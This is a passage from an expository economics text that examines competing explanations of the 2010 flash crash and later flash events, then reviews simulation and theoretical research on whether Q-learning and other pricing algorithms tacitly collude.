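How aggressively the program sold is also uncertain. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately and only posted offers that waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues, however, cite a finding by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately. If Nanex is right, the program could still have pushed prices down, but each sale would have required a buyer to choose to accept its offer.

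### High-frequency traders and market makers

The most common popular account of the crash is that high-frequency traders panicked or switched off. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified more than 15,000 accounts. They used only the three days before the crash to select accounts that traded a lot but kept their holdings small. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers, about 189 of which traded on an average day.

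They then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, and whether this relationship changed during the crash. For the high-frequency traders, it barely changed while prices fell but shifted during the rebound. For the market makers, it changed in both phases. Some market makers who had been active on the earlier days did not trade at all on 6 May.

The finding rules out a sudden change of strategy by the fastest traders, but their ordinary strategy could still do damage. On the three earlier days, they did about 34% of all the selling that took up waiting bids, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped and 15% in the first 100 sold afterwards. They were very good at selling just before a price fell, and they did much the same on 6 May.

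On a normal day this costs slower traders a fraction of a cent per dollar. On 6 May, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, and prices fell considerably further. Kyle judges that these traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, but that the traders softened the fall at first and then made it worse.

The trade records show only completed trades, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not see bids that traders posted and then cancelled. A program could have kept the same pattern of holdings while offering to buy far less.

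### Broken links between markets

Arbitrage normally protects a large seller. When someone sells many E-minis, arbitrageurs buy them and sell SPY or individual shares, which brings in buyers from those markets too. If arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that a breakdown in arbitrage between trading venues contributed to the crash. They measured how far prices for the same security differed between venues, assuming that healthy arbitrage keeps those prices close together. The clearest example in Menkveld's *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* is 3M, whose price on the BATS exchange drifted away from its price elsewhere just before it plunged. The pattern also held for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 worst-hit shares in the index. According to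 Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

At the widest gap, traders could buy the E-mini for over 1% less than the bid price for SPY. Arbitrageurs usually compete for far smaller differences, so many must have been unable or unwilling to trade. Yueshen estimates that selling in such a market cost the fund group $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4–5.6% of the value of its order.

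Some of the divergence between venues may instead be a symptom of the fall, because venues that update at slightly different moments appear to disagree when prices change very quickly. But the gaps opened before the steepest drops, which counts against this as a full explanation. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

Their account is also compatible with the staff report's. Arbitrageurs first carried the selling from futures to shares, then stopped connecting the two markets, which left each with only its own buyers. Angel's Senate testimony suggests why they might have stopped. Traders cannot trade safely when they cannot trust their price data, and much of the data that afternoon was bad. Many trading programs are set to stop in that situation.

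### One-sided order flow

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara located the fragility earlier in the day. In a 2011 paper they argued that orders had become so one-sided that market makers were likely to lose money by trading, and so had reason to leave. Their measure, known as VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the imbalance between buying and selling:

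*VPIN = average of |volume bought − volume sold| / total volume*

A contract counts as bought if the buyer started the trade and as sold if the seller did. A block with 700 contracts sold and 300 bought has an imbalance of 0.4, which is the difference divided by the total. VPIN averages this imbalance over recent blocks. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that VPIN was abnormally high in the hours before the crash and proposed it as a warning signal.

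Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in a 2014 reply. In their calculations, VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and predicted short-term volatility poorly. They attributed most of the predictive power it did have to its mechanical link with trading volume, which anyone can observe directly. Easley and his colleagues answered that the critics had misapplied the method.

The dispute is partly about how to tell purchases from sales. Easley and his colleagues estimated the split from price changes, so a sharp fall makes most of the volume look like selling. VPIN is therefore hard to use as independent evidence of what caused the fall. The idea behind VPIN is sounder than its use as a warning signal, since the trade records show a large imbalance between lasting buyers and sellers once the crash was under way.

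### Navinder Sarao's orders

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. On 6 May 2010 his program had kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. These orders looked like heavy selling pressure, and other traders' programs could be expected to lower their prices in response. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and was sentenced in 2020 to time served and a year's home detention.

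Navinder Sarao's guilty plea established that he had placed deceptive orders, but not how much they mattered to the crash. The CFTC alleged that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. An April 2015 commentary published by S&P Global compared him to a looter during a blackout, who deserves punishment but did not cause it. His orders were worth $170 million to $200 million, compared with $4.1 billion for the fund group's.

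That comparison slightly understates the prosecution's case, because spoof orders can influence prices without being executed if other programs react to them. The timing is a better argument in Sarao's defence. His program ran for more than two hours and stopped at about 2:40 pm, some five minutes before the low, and the steepest part of the fall came after he had withdrawn the orders. He had also used similar methods on many other days without a crash following. His orders may have helped to thin out the bids during the early afternoon, but they are unlikely to have triggered the crash.

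CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators had reached the same conclusion. But according to the staff report, the sale that triggered the crash took place in that market.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Most of these accounts can be true together. The order could have triggered the fall in a market where spoofing and bad news had already thinned the bids, and a breakdown in arbitrage could then have deepened it. The accounts differ on how much each factor contributed and what would have happened without it.

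Records of every order, including cancelled ones, would help most in testing explanations of the crash if they identified the accounts and covered futures and shares on a single accurate clock. If Sarao's orders had a large effect, other traders' bids should have shrunk as he added to his orders and started to return after 2:40. If broken arbitrage was decisive, arbitrageurs' orders should have disappeared before prices dropped in each market, and similar breakdowns on other days should also lead to sharp falls when somebody sells heavily. If the hot-potato account is right, the fund group's program should have sped up when high-frequency traders traded among themselves, even in seconds when no new seller arrived.

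Researchers still could not tell from orders alone what a program would have done in other circumstances. They would need the programs themselves to replay the afternoon with the sale spread over five hours, or with Sarao's orders removed. Firms keep their programs secret, and nobody can replay the decisions of people trading by hand. The nearest thing to such an experiment is the fund group's earlier sale, which took five hours and caused no crash. It supports the view that speed mattered, but it took place in a different market on a different day.

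On present evidence, the sell order is the best-supported trigger. The case that the market was fragile is even stronger, because without fragility no account explains why prices fell 5% rather than the predicted 0.6% or so.

### Later flash events

Similar events after 2010 suggest that the flash crash was not a freak occurrence. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within about 12 minutes, without significant news. Because a bond's yield falls when its price rises, this was a flash rally. Five US agencies studied it and found no single cause. They found no equivalent of the 75,000-contract order from 2010, though the amount on offer near the market price had shrunk sharply beforehand.

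Sterling lost about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading on 7 October 2016 and soon recovered much of it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) pointed to the small number of dealers active at that hour, sales of sterling by traders who had to hedge options, and stop-loss orders that added to the selling. A pause in sterling futures trading also seems to have led some firms to withdraw from the main currency market, since their programs relied on futures prices. The BIS saw the episode as another in a series of flash events that had spread to some of the world's largest markets.

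A more recent case had a much simpler trigger. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a selling program, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indices dropped for a few minutes.

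These events began in quite different ways. The one in 2013 was triggered by a false report of explosions at the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. The fragility is more consistent, since in the Treasury and sterling episodes, as in 2010, traders either had already reduced their offers to trade or withdrew them as the price moved. It has been less typical for single shares to collapse to a penny, partly because US exchanges now limit how far a share can move within a few minutes.

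Liquidity cascades are also older than high-frequency trading. In October 1987 many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures as prices fell, and Kyle and Obizhaeva count it among the mechanical strategies behind that month's crash. Some market participants had warned that this could happen. Computers have mainly made cascades faster, so that one can now end before anyone has decided how to respond.

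### Applying the three tests

The main programs trading on 6 May worked as their owners intended. The fund group's program sold 75,000 contracts at about the intended share of volume. High-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and programs that withdrew from the market protected their firms from losses. Even the penny trades resulted from stop-loss orders and stub quotes that worked as written. The main exception was faulty price data, which probably made the crash worse without starting it.

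Nobody is known to have intended the crash. Sarao did want other programs to lower their prices, but he was trying to profit from small movements, and no evidence suggests that he wanted or foresaw a crash. Any part of the fall that his orders caused resulted from deliberate exploitation of other traders' programs, like the conduct the Federal Trade Commission alleges against Amazon.

The result also depended on how the programs responded to one another. If everyone else's bids and trading volume had stayed at normal levels, the fund group's program would have sold for more than two hours and moved the price by perhaps 0.6%. The flash crash therefore counts as an emergent outcome, though the case is weaker than for the fly book, whose two pricing rules are known.

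The Citigroup episode does not qualify as an emergent outcome. The selling program followed mistyped instructions, and a sale that large would have pushed prices down whatever other programs did. The Treasury rally looks like the purest case of these, since it involved no giant order and no known manipulator, but it has no settled explanation, so it is hard to show that the programs' reactions to one another produced it.

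## Tacit collusion by learning algorithms

The booksellers' bots and the fund group's selling program followed fixed rules, so their profits and losses never changed their behavior. A learning algorithm revises its pricing rule in response to the profits it earns. If two such programs compete for long enough, each may learn to stop undercutting the other, because undercutting soon leads both to lower their prices.

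*Tacit collusion* means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, because each expects the others to punish undercutting. Members of a cartel rely on the same threat but have also agreed on a price. A high price alone doesn't prove tacit collusion. One also has to know whether the other sellers would punish a price cut.

### When colluding pays

Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price, and each will switch to the competitive price forever if the other undercuts. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let *C* be a seller's profit per round while both collude, *D* its profit in the round it undercuts, and *N* its profit per round at the competitive price. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned next round.

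Colluding forever is worth *C* + *δC* + *δ*²*C* + …, or *C* / (1 − *δ*). Undercutting brings *D* once and *N* in every later round, which is worth *D* + *δN* / (1 − *δ*). Colluding is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

The numerator is the one-off gain from undercutting. The denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later round, *C* − *N*. In Pindyck's two-firm market, where the three profits were $16, $20.50 and $12, the threshold is 4.5 / 8.5, or about 0.53.

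Most of the debate about pricing algorithms concerns a different market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated. Two sellers offer similar products, each with a marginal cost of 1. Customers buy from one seller, from the other or not at all, and the first seller's share of them is

*x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1), where *x* = e^(4 × (2 − price))

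| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's share | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% | 0.337 |
| Seller undercuts the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62% | 0.412 |

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the first two profits as 0.2229 and 0.3375, and the demand formula gives the third as 0.4117. The threshold is therefore 0.0742 / 0.1888, or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 40%.

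The simulated sellers had a discount factor of 0.95, far above the threshold. At that level, colluding forever is worth 6.75 and undercutting only 4.65.

Collusion can last when the condition holds, but it won't necessarily arise. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. To collude without communicating, sellers have to arrive at both a high price and a way of punishing undercutting, and some economists doubted that programs could do this by trial and error.

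### How Q-learning chooses a price

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or *state*, and a column for every price it may charge. In the Calvano experiment, the state was the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous round. Each seller had 15 possible prices, evenly spaced from 1.43 to 1.97, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the long-run profit from charging price *a* in state *s*.

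In each round, the program goes through four steps:

1. It finds the row for the current state.
2. It picks either a random price or the one with the highest estimate in that row.
3. It records its profit, *π*, and the new state, *s*′.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves all the others alone.

The update rule is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × highest *Q* in row *s*′]

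where the learning rate *α* determines how far each new result moves the old estimate. Suppose *α* is 0.15, the cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.34, and the highest estimate in the next row is 6.00. The new evidence is worth 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.04. The cell moves 15% of the way there, to 5.16.

The same rule can teach a program that undercutting is costly. A price cut may earn 0.41 at once, but if the rival tends to respond with its own cut, the highest estimate in the next row may be only 5.00. The program's "expectation" of punishment is just the resulting lower number in the cell for the price cut, which is 0.41 + 0.95 × 5.00 = 5.16, compared with 6.04 for leaving the price alone.

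Random choices, known as exploration, become rarer over time. The probability of a random price in round *t* is e^(−*βt*), where *β* controls how quickly exploration fades. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, *β* was 0.000004, so the programs chose 67% of their prices at random after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. They visited each cell about 20 times through random choice alone.

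Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learner finds the best strategy if its environment is stable and it explores enough. The proof doesn't cover two learners, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing, so researchers have to run simulations and check what the programs have learned.

### The Calvano experiment

Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of *α* with 100 values of *β* and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. A session ended when both programs' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point, taking about 400,000 rounds with limited exploration and several million with extensive exploration.

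To measure the result, they used the *profit gain*, which places average profit on a scale from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1):

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings and averaged 85% in the one they examined most closely. In that setting, each seller earned about 0.320 per round, about 44% more than under competition.

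Profit gain overstates the effect on prices. In almost a fifth of the cases where both programs settled on the same price, that price was 1.78. This is only two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the demand formula gives a profit gain of 87%, because profits change little near the monopoly price.

The two sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of the sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, usually repeating every two rounds.

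Calvano and colleagues then tested whether a threat of punishment kept the prices up. They forced one program to undercut for a single round, then let both continue with the strategies they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by charging about 1.54, regardless of the size of the original cut. The forced cut reduced the undercutting seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, by 3–4% on average.

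When the forced cut was small, both programs charged even less in the following round, which would not happen if prices were simply drifting back after a disturbance. The program that had undercut also kept its own price low once it was free to choose again, before its rival had reacted, because its table already favoured a low price in that situation.

The algorithms learned a much milder punishment than a grim trigger. It was short, and prices stayed above the competitive level throughout. Grim triggers never appeared, probably because random exploration would soon have set one off and trapped both sellers at low prices.

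Calvano and colleagues also compared the strategy each program had learned with the best possible response to its rival's final strategy. In half of the sessions, both programs were responding as well as they could to the prices that actually occurred. Across all sessions, the average shortfall was 0.2% of profit.

| Change to the baseline market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
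| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

The last result is close to what the theory predicts, since 0.35 is below the threshold for sustaining the monopoly price. Part of the remaining 16% may come from the price list, which does not include the exact competitive price. Rounding up to the next available price would alone produce a profit gain of 12%. Profits were also close to competitive when the programs could not remember past prices and so could not punish each other.

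### Sellers that take turns

Calvano's sellers change their prices simultaneously, which real shops rarely do. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, let two Q-learners take turns instead, so each responded to a price its rival had already posted. The products were identical, and all customers bought from the cheaper seller. Each program could choose from seven prices between 0 and 1 and saw only the rival's current price, so its Q-table had 49 cells.

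Klein ran the market 1,000 times, for 500,000 rounds each. In 667 runs, the programs reached a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could do better given the other's strategy. In 241 of these, both charged the monopoly price of 0.50. Klein then forced one program in each of these 241 runs to undercut the other. Prices fell for a few rounds and then jumped back to 0.50, and the program that had undercut lost money overall.

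When Klein allowed 25 prices, the programs instead undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. Within each run, the same seller always made the jump, and the other took advantage of the first seller's high price. Average profits remained above the competitive benchmark, but almost none of these runs ended in an equilibrium, since one of the two sellers could have earned more with a different strategy. Klein's clearest evidence of tacit collusion therefore comes from a market with very few possible prices.

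### Price patterns that resemble punishment

Den Boer and colleagues object that a price war after a forced cut doesn't prove collusion. Their counterexample uses a version of Calvano's market in which each seller can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price. Both sellers charge the monopoly price unless seller A undercut seller B in the previous round.

If someone forces A to undercut once, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. A loses by undercutting if its discount factor is above 0.27, so the pair seems to punish undercutting. But A never reacts when B undercuts, so B could earn 0.368 instead of 0.337 by undercutting in every round, and the high price persists only because B has not learned to do this.

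This is a real weakness of the forced-cut test, particularly as Calvano and colleagues report mostly averages over many sessions. Their direct check of the strategies is less vulnerable. It would detect the counterexample, because B earns about 8% less than it could. Similarly, if both sellers charge 1.78 in the full market, a seller whose rival never reacted could earn roughly 10% more in every round by cutting its price to about 1.60. The average shortfall was 0.2%, so there can't have been many sessions in which undercutting would have gone unpunished.

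Den Boer and colleagues also counted how often Q-learners found collusive strategies in the two-price market. Only two of the possible equilibria, the grim trigger and "win-stay, lose-shift", involve punishment. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% with both using the grim trigger. Another 3.6% ended with competitive prices in every state, and about 53% reached no equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time.

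Many of the high prices in that market therefore did not depend on a stable threat. The finding undermines the claim that Q-learners collude *systematically*, but confirms that they sometimes collude. The percentages apply to the two-price market and can't be carried over to one with 15 prices, which has far too many strategies to list.

### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or 24 years at one round every 15 minutes. The researchers point out that trading programs could complete millions of rounds within days, but their model doesn't describe a financial market.

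The critics add that the profits come too late to matter to the sellers. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds contribute less than 0.1% of the total value. During those rounds, the programs choose almost every price at random. They still earn more than competitive sellers would, 0.280 a round instead of 0.223, but only because 13 of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. Random pricing alone gives a profit gain of about 50%. If the price list were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn only 0.172 a round.

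This calculation shows that early profits in the simulation are not evidence for or against collusion. It is a weaker objection to the final profit gain, which Calvano and colleagues measured after exploration had practically ended. When they also extended the price list down to just below marginal cost, the profit gain stayed above 60%.

The argument about discounting assumes that firms really have a discount factor of 0.95 per round. If a round lasts 15 minutes, such a firm would value a dollar due in three and a half hours at about 50 cents. A real firm's discount factor per round would be very close to 1, so it would care about profits far in the future. Q-learning works poorly with discount factors that high. In the two-price market, the share of runs ending in collusive equilibria fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, and Klein's programs also failed to learn properly.

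Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train them in a simulation first. To test this, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose most of the way back in less than a tenth of the original time. What a program learns about one rival therefore helps little at first against another, though it shortens the next round of learning. Den Boer and colleagues, however, cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who found that collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market.

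### Too little exploration, or too much

A program that stops exploring too early may never discover that undercutting rivals is profitable. Calvano and colleagues call the high prices that result from this *spurious* collusion, and high prices backed by punishment *genuine* collusion. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that much of the apparent collusion between Q-learners is spurious. According to den Boer and colleagues' summary, *Collusion by mistake*, a later paper by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, reported that more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices.

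Too little exploration does not seem to be the whole explanation, because prices should then fall as exploration is extended. In Calvano's experiment, the profit gain tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and each new result changed the estimates only slightly. More sessions also ended in equilibrium when the programs explored more. In the critics' own results for the two-price market, 55% of runs ended in a collusive equilibrium when exploration faded very slowly (*β* = 0.000001), but only 1% did when it faded ten thousand times as fast.

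Long exploration favours genuine collusion only if it eventually stops. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which Q-learners that kept choosing enough random prices did not collude. The two-price market suggests that a seller gains little from keeping its price high while its rival still chooses a large share of prices at random, because the rival will often undercut it anyway. In that market, win-stay, lose-shift became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 rounds, when the random share had fallen to 29%.

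The way a program learns from each round matters too. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave Q-learners enough information to also update their estimates for prices they had not charged. These programs learned faster and ended up with competitive prices. Asker and colleagues also studied programs that, like Calvano's, update only the estimate for the price they charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues responded in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explored mechanically instead of at random, and that such learners develop genuine collusion when they explore at random. This response defends the original experiment, but it also implies that the result depends on details a firm might choose for unrelated reasons.

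### Matched competitors

In most of these simulations, both sellers run the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation would seem to require an explicit cartel agreement. It also reports that Q-learning earned less than the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried. A firm that compared the two would have no reason to choose Q-learning.

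There is some evidence that mismatched sellers find it harder to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put a Q-learner in a market with a language model. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner's strategy was frozen and 8% above it when it kept learning, compared with 22% for two patient language models. However, each test lasted only 1,000 rounds, which is very short for a Q-learner.

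Unequal patience also makes collusion harder in theory. Both sellers have to meet the threshold, so whether collusion can last depends on the less patient one. If one of Calvano's sellers had a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.30, the second would undercut the monopoly price despite the grim trigger.

It isn't clear how often real sellers are matched in this way. Firms that buy the same pricing software may run similar algorithms without planning to. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and Klein presents Q-learning only as a proof of concept. The experiments establish that a simple program can learn to punish undercutting, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many sellers use programs that do.

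### What the theorems prove

Simulations do not show whether another run or setting would have produced a different outcome. Recent theorems partly settle this for certain kinds of learning algorithms.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, study Q-learners that explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. They give conditions on the learners' tables of estimates under which a high price becomes permanent once exploration ends, and prove that the learners meet these conditions with positive probability even if every estimate starts at zero.

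In the proof, both sellers happen to pick the same high price in every round of exploration, so the estimate for that price rises while the estimates for all others stay at zero. When exploration ends, neither program has any record of what undercutting would earn. The same argument works for any price that yields a profit, including the competitive price, so chance during exploration determines the final market price.

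In Calvano's terms, this lock-in is spurious because it involves no punishment. Its guaranteed minimum probability is also small. With two sellers and 15 prices, the chance of both picking a particular price in the first round alone is 1 in 225. Other sequences may lead to the same result, so the true probability could be much higher. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that produce a grim trigger, which is a stable form of collusion if the sellers are patient enough.

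Bertrand and colleagues (2025) studied the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-price market. According to a summary by Chica and colleagues, the paper proves that Q-learners learn win-stay, lose-shift under certain conditions, including starting estimates that are too optimistic. High starting estimates encourage a program to try every option, because each one at first earns less than estimated. But the proof assumes that both players share a single table, which is an extreme form of matching.

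Theory rules out high profits for some algorithms that minimise *regret*, the extra profit a seller could have made by choosing differently against the prices its rivals charged. Under a stricter version, swap regret, the seller checks for each price it has used whether a different price would have earned more on those occasions. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that when two sellers of identical products both eliminate swap regret, their average profits fall to at most the margin of a single price step.

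If both sellers often charge $10 and share the customers, each could have won all of them on those occasions by charging $9.99. Eliminating regret over that missed profit means abandoning $10, and the same reasoning then applies to the next price down. Because the regret calculation takes the rival's past prices as given, it excludes the fear of retaliation on which tacit collusion depends.

The weaker version, external regret, compares the seller's record only with the best single price it could have charged throughout. Algorithms that eliminate only this regret can still lead to high prices. Bichler and colleagues also tested seven standard algorithms, none of them Q-learning. After 10 million rounds with identical products, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 possible pairings. In one of the other three, two copies of the same algorithm kept prices near the maximum without any threat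 of punishment.

### Is learned collusion emergent?

These simulations meet the first test because the programs did the task they were given, seeking long-run profit by trial and error. A simpler rule may have done it better, which would make Q-learning a poor choice of tool, but the programs did not malfunction.

The second test depends on why the sellers use the program. Calvano's programs were not instructed to collude and had no way to communicate, so they were not designed to produce high prices. A firm would be aiming at high prices if it installed a learning program because it had read that such programs raise them. So would two firms that agreed to use the same settings.

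Genuine collusion also passes the third test. If a rival always charged 1.78, a program that explored enough would learn to charge about 1.60. A colluding program stays at 1.78 only because its rival would respond to a price cut. Spurious collusion is harder to classify, because a program that has never learned what undercutting earns would stay at 1.78 even against a rival that never reacts.

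## High prices without any threat of punishment

A program can punish a price cut only if it reacts to what its rival charged. Some programs never react to rivals' prices, yet their own prices can still end up far above the competitive level. In some markets this happens because the programs estimate demand incorrectly, as in the spurious collusion between Q-learners that stop exploring too early. In others the programs make no mistake, and no seller could earn more by changing its program.

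### Sellers that experiment in step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two sellers whose programs ignored each other. Neither program used the rival's price, so both treated its effect on sales as random noise. They chose prices by a method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which in its basic form gives every price a score:

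*score = average profit at this price + √(2 ln t / n)*

Here *t* is the current round and *n* is the number of times the program has tried the price. The square root is a bonus for rarely tried prices, and the program always charges the price with the highest score. A true monopolist using UCB would eventually find the best price.

In the simulated market, production costs nothing, and each seller sells

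0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

units. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Suppose the sellers can choose only between these two.

| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.192 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |

A price of 0.40 earns more than 0.80 whatever the rival charges. UCB begins by trying each price once. Suppose seller A starts with 0.40 and seller B with 0.80, and they swap in round two. Each has then earned 0.240 at the low price and nothing at the high one. Because their records match, they pick the same price in round three, which keeps their records matched, so they charge the same price in every later round too. From then on, each seller earns 0.192 in a round at the high price and 0.144 in a round at the low price, and the first two rounds count for less and less in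 the averages. Hansen and colleagues prove that if demand has no random element, the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero.

Each program's estimate of its own demand wrongly includes the effect of the rival's price changes. If the rival's price stayed fixed, a seller that raised its price by 0.10 would lose 0.09 units of sales. When both prices rise together, it loses only 0.03, so customers appear much less sensitive to price than they are. Based on that mistaken estimate, the most profitable price is exactly 0.80. A seller that knew the real demand curve could drop its price to 0.53 while its rival stayed at 0.80, and earn a third more.

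The full simulations allowed 91 prices, ran for 2 million rounds and added random noise to profits. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, the median price fell from 0.75 to 0.47, and the share of runs in which the two sellers ended within a cent of each other fell from 69% to 3%. Prices fell because noise puts the two programs out of sync. Programs that instead tried a random price 1% of the time ended at about 0.41.

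UCB is also the algorithm that kept prices near the maximum in the tests by Bichler and colleagues. On a scale from marginal cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1), the prices set by two UCB programs ended at 0.93.

There is little evidence from real shops. Hansen and colleagues reanalysed the Amazon prices that Chen, Mislove and Wilson had collected, comparing the top two sellers of 830 products. The two sellers' prices moved together more closely, and were higher relative to other sellers' prices, where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. That fits the theory, but nobody knows which of these sellers used learning programs. The correlation was strongest between sellers whom Chen and colleagues had not classed as likely bot users. Their method could detect only bots that follow rivals' prices, so the remaining sellers might have used programs that ignore rivals,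 or no program at all.

### Estimates that go wrong together

The behavior of two programs can stay linked even when each experiments at random. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied simple Q-learners that keep no record of past prices and experiment independently. These programs can fall into cycles in which they charge the high price most of the time.

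With the profits in the table above, a cycle would go roughly as follows. Both programs charge 0.80, and their estimates for that price settle near 0.192. One program tries 0.40 at random, earns 0.240 and switches to it. The other now earns nothing and soon switches too, before its estimate for 0.80 has fallen far. Both then earn only 0.144, so their estimates for 0.40 drop. They rarely try 0.80 during this period, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both charged it. Once their estimates for 0.40 fall below those for 0.80, the programs go back to 0.80.

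Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The programs experiment independently, but their errors are correlated because each program's profit depends on both prices. The cycles disappear if a program updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, including those it seldom charges.

### What a program learns from each sale

A pricing program can update its estimate for every price by working out what the prices it didn't charge would have earned. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) measured how much difference this makes. The two sellers offered identical products with a marginal cost of 2, and buyers would pay up to 10. The sellers' programs kept no history and gave no weight to future profits, so they couldn't make threats or respond to them.

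| What the program uses in each round | Final price in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Only the profit it actually earned | 5.06 to 10, median 8.34 |
| The profit every possible price would have earned | 2.13 in every run |
| Its own sales, and the fact that demand falls as price rises | 2.03 to 3.84, median 2.13 |

All the programs started with estimates higher than any price could earn, so they tried many prices. In the least informed version, a seller earns nothing when its rival charges less, and its estimate for the price it charged falls. The search ends when both programs happen to charge the same price and neither has a better estimate for another price. When both charge 8.34, each earns 3.17. A seller could win every customer and earn about 6.24 by charging one step less, but its estimate for that price is low because it mostly tried it when the rival charged even less.

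The third version needs very little extra information. If a seller charges $7 and sells nothing, it would also have sold nothing at $8, so a single failure can lower the estimates for all higher prices. Asker and colleagues expect a sophisticated pricing program to use this reasoning. If they are right, the median of 8.34 is a poor forecast for real markets.

A longer study by the same economists, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), found that the effect mostly vanished with five sellers. Random experiments lowered prices only modestly. When the programs valued future profits and could remember past prices, even the best-informed ones settled above the competitive price, though well below the others. Asker and colleagues compared these results with those of programs without memory and concluded that much of the excess was unrelated to punishment. Some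 of the high prices that look like tacit collusion in simulations may therefore come from poor information.

### A faster rival

In every market described so far in this section, at least one seller could have earned more by undercutting. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe a market where prices are high even though both sellers make the best choices they can. They developed the model after observing that large online retailers differ greatly in how often they change prices.

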